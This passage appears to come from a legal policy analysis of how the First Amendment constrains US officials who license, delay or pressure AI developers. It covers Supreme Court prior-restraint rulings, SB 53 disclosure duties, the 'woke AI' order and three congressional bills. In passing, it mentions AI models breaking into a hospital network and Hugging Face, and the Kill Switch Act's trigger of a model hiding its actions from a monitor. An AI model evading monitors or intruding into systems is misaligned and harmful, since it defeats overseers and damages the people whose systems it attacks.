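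A content rule can force the company to publish truthful safety information, such as the sentence about the hospital, whereas a licensing official can demand the same facts in confidence and may then use them as grounds to refuse the licence.

| Case | What officials decide on | Can the public see the demand? | Can a court review it? | Spread beyond the demand | Truthful safety information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
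| US broadcast licences | Whether a station keeps its licence | Orders yes, private requests no | Yes, but usually only after an order | Wide | Hardly at issue |
| EU code of practice | Whether a developer meets its safety duties | The code yes, most requests to companies no | Yes | None clearly shown | Mostly goes to the regulator |
| State disclosure laws (content rule) | Whether documents are complete and honest | Yes | Yes | Possibly vaguer promises | Developers must publish some of it |
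| Pentagon designation | Which products contractors may use | Yes | Yes, and two courts disagreed | Wide | Judges cited the company's own candour against it |
| Export order on Fable 5 | Who may use a model | Partly | Yes in principle, but no court ruled | Wide | More goes to officials in confidence |
| Federal review of new models | Who gets a model early | No | With difficulty | British testers lost access for a time | Nobody has to publish it |
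| White House demand for incident reports | How promptly developers report | Yes, but without clear terms | With difficulty, until officials enforce it | Too early to tell | Officials want more but offer no protection |
| China's filing system (licence and content rule) | What a chatbot says | The standard yes, officials' own tests no | Doubtful in practice | Limited by a test for excessive refusals | Little required on severe risks |
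| China's draft export rules | Which technology leaves the country | Yes | Doubtful in practice | Possibly earlier releases | Test results could bring a model under control |
| US order against "woke AI" (content rule) | The slant of models the government buys | Yes | Yes | Could reach other customers | Encourages some documentation |

Of the measures in the table, only the state laws always require large developers to publish the results of their risk assessments. Under the other American measures, either the information goes to officials or the developer decides what to publish.

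### Five Supreme Court rulings

American judges use the term *prior restraint* for a rule that requires permission before someone speaks, and they distrust such rules more than penalties imposed afterwards. Five Supreme Court rulings bear on whether officials could lawfully make an AI developer wait for permission to publish.

Ronald Freedman showed a film at his Baltimore cinema without first submitting it to Maryland's censors. The state conceded that it would have approved the film. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) the Court still overturned his conviction, because the state's system could keep a film off the screen for as long as an exhibitor's appeal took. The Court required three safeguards:

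- The censor, not the exhibitor, has to prove that the film is unprotected.
- Within a short, fixed period, the censor must either grant the licence or go to court.
- The court must then decide promptly.

*City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer Publishing Co.* (1988) concerned an Ohio mayor's discretion to grant or refuse annual permits for newspaper vending boxes on public land, and to attach any terms that seemed necessary. The Court ruled, by four votes to three, that a newspaper could sue without first applying for a permit. Justice William Brennan reasoned that a newspaper in that position might soften its coverage to please the mayor, and that without fixed criteria nobody could tell why the mayor had refused a permit. He limited the ruling to permits closely connected with expression, because others, such as building permits, give officials little opportunity to censor anyone.

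The other three rulings concern pressure without a licence. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for young people. It could not ban books, but its notices mentioned that it could recommend prosecutions, and police officers visited one distributor to ask what he had done about the lists. He withdrew the books. The Court ruled that this was unconstitutional censorship, even though the distributor was in theory free to ignore the notices.

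*NRA v. Vullo* (2024) involved New York's Department of Financial Services, which will also house the state's new AI office. The National Rifle Association alleged that the department's head, Maria Vullo, had offered to be lenient about an insurer's unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The Supreme Court unanimously let the case proceed. Officials may try to persuade a company, but they may not threaten it to punish or suppress someone's speech. To tell persuasion from threats, judges consider the official's tone, the official's power over the company, whether the company felt threatened, and whether the official mentioned consequences. An appeals court held in 2025 that Vullo was personally immune, which made it harder for the NRA to get damages.

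In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and five social media users accused federal officials of pressing platforms to remove posts about Covid-19 and elections. The Supreme Court dismissed the case 6–3 without deciding whether the pressure was lawful, because the plaintiffs had not shown that particular officials caused particular removals or were likely to cause more. The platforms had their own reasons for removing posts.

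### Delaying a release and holding back a report

Suppose an official wants a developer to delay a model's release for 30 days and to withhold a report on how the model broke into a hospital network. The report is clearly speech, but the Supreme Court has never decided whether releasing a model is also speech.

| Ruling | Delaying the model | Holding back the report |
|---|---|---|
| *Freedman* | If the law requires approval and a release counts as speech, the official may need a short deadline and a quick route to court | The same safeguards are the minimum, and a court would probably demand much more |
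| *Lakewood* | The developer could challenge a law with no criteria before applying, if a judge sees a release as closely connected with expression | The developer could challenge such a law before applying |
| *Bantam Books* | Calling the request voluntary does not save it if the official hints at punishment, but the delay must restrict speech | A hint of punishment would probably make the request unlawful |
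| *Vullo* | The developer must show a threat aimed at speech, and a real worry about hacking suggests another aim | The aim is clear, so the case depends on whether there was a threat |
| *Murthy* | The developer can testify about why it waited, but a customer would struggle to prove the cause | An outsider may not even know that the report exists |

Whether *Lakewood* applies to AI licences depends on whether a model is more like a newspaper box or a building. A model that answers millions of people's questions has something in common with a newspaper. But an official's worry that the model can break into computers is closer to a worry that a building might collapse.

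If a court treated the federal review as a licence for speech, the review would be hard to defend under *Freedman* and *Lakewood* because it has no published criteria and no overall time limit. The White House can reply that nobody needs its approval. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) argues that a compulsory scheme without authority from Congress would quickly fail in court. Keeping the review voluntary avoids that problem and also makes the review harder to challenge as a prior restraint.

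The letter that ended the Fable order might be easier to challenge in court. Commerce was using a real licensing power, and Lutnick reserved the right to restore the licence requirement without saying what would count as a breach of Anthropic's commitments. That discretion is close to the mayor's in *Lakewood*, if a judge accepts that access to Fable involves expression.

The GPT-5.6 request is a mixed case under *Vullo*. It came from a government that had just shut down a rival's models, but nobody has reported that officials mentioned a penalty. A court might find a veiled threat and still rule against OpenAI because officials were worried about hacking and had no evident interest in suppressing speech.

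A request to hold back the hospital report would be more open to legal challenge but would not always be unlawful. If the report described a flaw that the hospital had not yet fixed, an official could reasonably ask the developer to wait a week, just as officials sometimes ask newspapers to delay stories about secret operations. The request would become unlawful if the official tied it to the developer's next export permit.

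*Murthy* is the most practical obstacle for anyone except the developer. OpenAI's announcement that it had limited GPT-5.6 at the government's request would help a customer prove what caused the delay. But OpenAI also said that its own uncertainty about the model favoured a phased release, so the government could argue, as it did successfully in *Murthy*, that the company had its own reasons for acting. The developer can prove the most, but it also depends on officials for its next release.

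### Licensing models and classifying research

The constitutional case for licensing AI rests partly on treating a model differently from a research paper. Mark and Scher argued in *Governing AI R&D* (2025) that courts would probably let the government require approval before a developer releases a dangerous model, but that a scheme to classify AI research would be much harder to defend in court. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns to halt the development of superintelligence.

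One argument ties First Amendment protection partly to whether people read the material. Training algorithms are probably protected because engineers write and discuss them, but model weights probably aren't, because nobody reads them that way. A model's answers may count as the speech of the person using it, with the model serving as a tool, like a painter's brush.

Even if a release counts as speech, Mark and Scher expect courts to uphold approval regulation if the statute includes clear standards, prompt decisions, court review and a duty on the government to justify a refusal. A test of a model's ability to do something, such as take control of a computer, might count as *content-neutral*, meaning that it does not single out a topic or viewpoint. The government would then need only an important interest and a rule substantially related to it. But a test of whether a model writes instructions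 for a biological weapon depends on what the model writes, so a judge might apply *strict scrutiny*, which requires a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored rule.

Stopping a research paper is harder to justify. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Mark and Scher take from it the test that a court may stop publication only if it would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". They found only one case that dealt directly with information classified from the moment of its creation. In that case, a federal judge in 1979 stopped *The Progressive* magazine from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after another newspaper printed similar information, so no higher court reviewed the judge's decision.

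The distinction is broadly persuasive, but parts of the argument are weaker than they look. Mark and Scher compare weights with object code, which they say the appeals court in *Bernstein* declined to protect. But that case involved source code. The judges left the status of object code open, and the court later withdrew the opinion. Mark and Scher also suggest that a content-neutral scheme would not need procedural safeguards. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court exempted such schemes from the *Freedman* rules, but it still required adequate standards and effective court review, which the federal review lacks.

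Their precedent for passing strict scrutiny is *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Court let Congress ban legal training for designated terrorist groups without requiring proof that an attack was imminent. This helps the government's case, because the harm from a new model is also uncertain. But the ban covered help given in coordination with those groups or under their direction. People remained free to speak independently, and a developer that releases a model to everyone isn't coordinating with terrorists.

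Mark and Scher wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet demonstrated destruction by AI. The break-in at Hugging Face is better evidence that the danger is real. It would help officials defend a review of AI models' hacking abilities, but one repaired intrusion is far from enough to justify banning a paper.

Models and research are hard to separate in practice. A system card may describe new ways of testing or attacking a model. An official who tried to classify the card would have to meet the Pentagon Papers test, but one who could refuse the model a licence might only need to ask the developer privately to leave out a chapter. If the law permits licences for models but protects papers, officials therefore have a reason to use licences to control papers, unless the licensing law forbids it.

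### When safety disclosure becomes compelled speech

The First Amendment also limits laws that force companies to speak. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court let Ohio require lawyers who advertised "no fee" cases to say in the ads that clients might still owe costs. Under that ruling, a state can require a business to give factual and uncontroversial information about its services if the duty is reasonable and not too burdensome.

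Courts are stricter when a law requires companies to state a judgement. In 2015 a federal appeals court struck down a rule that made companies say whether their products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'", a reference to minerals that fund war in the Democratic Republic of Congo. The judges thought the phrase made companies confess moral responsibility. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), another appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. It held that the reports forced companies to take positions on contested political questions.

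Much of SB 53 seems to meet this standard because it requires developers to disclose facts about a product, such as a model's release date, the languages it supports and the extent of outside testing. The duty to summarise catastrophic risk assessments is more open to challenge, because experts disagree about how to estimate such risks. California could answer that the developer chooses its own methods and reports its own conclusions, including a conclusion that the risk is low. A law that required every developer to publish the statement "this model could cause a catastrophe" would be much harder to defend.

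Confidential reports raise less concern because the company does not have to tell the public anything. A duty to report a break-in within 15 days resembles the reporting duties that banks and drug makers already have. No such law backed the White House's October demand for openness, so a developer punished for staying silent could argue both that officials lacked authority and that they were compelling it to speak.

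### The order against "woke AI"

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which uses federal purchasing to influence what models say. Agencies may buy only language models that answer truthfully, acknowledge uncertainty and meet a standard of "ideological neutrality", which rules out manipulating answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). If an agency cancels a contract because the company broke these terms and didn't fix the problem, the company pays to remove the model.

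This is a content rule, and Trump imposed it openly. It also encourages some disclosure, because a company can help show that its model is neutral by revealing its instructions to the model or its test results. In guidance issued in December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to ask for documents such as system cards.

The order responds to a real problem. Mark and Scher cite research that found political biases in models trained by standard methods, and note that safety training can worsen some of them. But an official still has to decide what "neutral" means. A model that summarises the evidence on racial discrimination in hiring might strike one official as truthful and another as dogmatic. A cautious developer could avoid the risk of an unfavourable judgement by having its model say less about the subject.

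The government has wide freedom to choose what it buys, but less freedom to control what a supplier says elsewhere. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court ruled that the government could not require groups to adopt its view on prostitution in order to receive money for fighting AIDS. The order on AI applies only to models that agencies buy, and Trump wrote that the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market. The order could still affect those models, because changing one model for everybody may cost a developer less than training a separate version for the government, as Anthropic did with Claude Gov.

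Critics of the secret federal review fear that officials could use it to make similar demands without anyone finding out, but no such demand is documented. The known conditions for Fable's return all concerned security and future cooperation, and Just Security's highly critical account of the review mentions no request to change a model's opinions. The closest documented demand is the Pentagon's insistence on "all lawful uses", which concerned what Claude would refuse to do for the military.

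The lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring while the framework and OpenAI's "many changes" to GPT-5.6 remain secret. The fear also has a precedent in the FCC's pressure on ABC over Kimmel. Requiring officials to put every requested change in writing would help, even if they published the list only after the model's release.

### Limits in three bills

Three proposals in Congress would put some federal powers over AI into law. They differ in how well they limit officials through published thresholds, deadlines, written reasons and a right of appeal.

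The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* is a discussion draft from U.S. House members Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Its thresholds are public and much like California's. Developers would not need permission to release a model, so officials could not delay a release by withholding approval. Large developers would publish safety frameworks and hire auditors licensed by CAISI. Developers would have to report any loss of control, theft of weights or failure of a safeguard within 15 days, even if nobody was harmed. California's law does not cover most incidents of these kinds that cause no harm.

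The draft would also bar governments from using information a company shares with CAISI under its testing programme to regulate the activity concerned. This would lower q, the chance in the earlier calculation that a company loses permission after disclosure. The protection appears not to cover compulsory incident reports, which come under a different section, although those reports need it most.

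Another part of the draft defines *jawboning* as any official or unofficial effort to influence, pressure, coerce or induce someone to restrict, promote or alter lawful expression. This definition is broader than *Vullo* because it covers polite persuasion as well as threats. It would cover a request to hold back the hospital report, but might not cover a request to delay a model. But the draft would only order the Commerce Department, which sent Anthropic the export order, to study the practice.

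The draft's safety provisions became a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. According to PolicyRisk, it would apply to developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, and put stricter duties on those with $5 billion and $10 billion respectively. Officials could raise these thresholds by public rule, but a change could not take effect for at least 180 days. Developers could therefore work out in advance whether the law covered them, which they cannot do under the federal review.

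The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, according to a summary by BillTrack50. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), from the U.S. House of Representatives, defines that phrase as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", which gives a developer little idea of how close a danger must be before officials can act.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) sets out the procedure for an emergency order in more detail. It would cover systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop, if the company earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to limit a model or shut it down after a "covered incident". These incidents include unintended behaviour that kills at least 10 people or does $100 million of damage, and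 a model hiding its actions from a monitor.

| Limit on officials | What the AI Kill Switch Act provides |
|---|---|
| Published thresholds | Yes, though officials would update the definitions every year |
| Deadline | Five days to answer a company's request for reconsideration, and silence counts as refusal |
| Written reasons | A report to Congress, but none owed to the company |
| Appeal | To the D.C. Circuit within 60 days, with no deadline for the court |

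If the Secretary ordered a shutdown at noon on 1 March, the company would have until noon on 3 March to ask for reconsideration. The Secretary could take until noon on 8 March to answer, and the model would stay offline throughout. If the Secretary refused, the company would have to persuade a court to lift the order. Under *Freedman*, the Secretary would have to go to court instead, but a judge might not apply that rule to a model that was already causing damage.

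The definition of an incident is also loose. It includes any case outside structured testing in which a model pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, which could include an AI office assistant deleting the wrong files. The order must be proportionate, so a shutdown would be hard to justify in that case. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, warned that officials were more likely to misuse the power than to use it to stop an intrusion. He also expected companies to do no more for safety than the law required.

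The bill would probably not have allowed the June order against Fable, because a jailbreak in which a person directs the model is not by itself a covered incident. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* points out that the break-in at Hugging Face would not necessarily have triggered the bill, because it happened during a test. But the bill leaves Commerce's export powers in place, so an official who could not meet its conditions might still send another export letter. A new procedure would therefore protect developers only if Congress also restricted the older powers.

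Representatives introduced the FRONTIER and Kill Switch bills on 23 July 2026. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that the House Science Committee had approved 11 bills containing most of the Great American package, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September. The FRONTIER Act was still before the Energy and Commerce Committee. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a possible vote on a combined bill in December. The original draft would override state laws on model development for three years, and Trahan's office said the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would come under federal control. Congress had passed none of the three proposals by late November.
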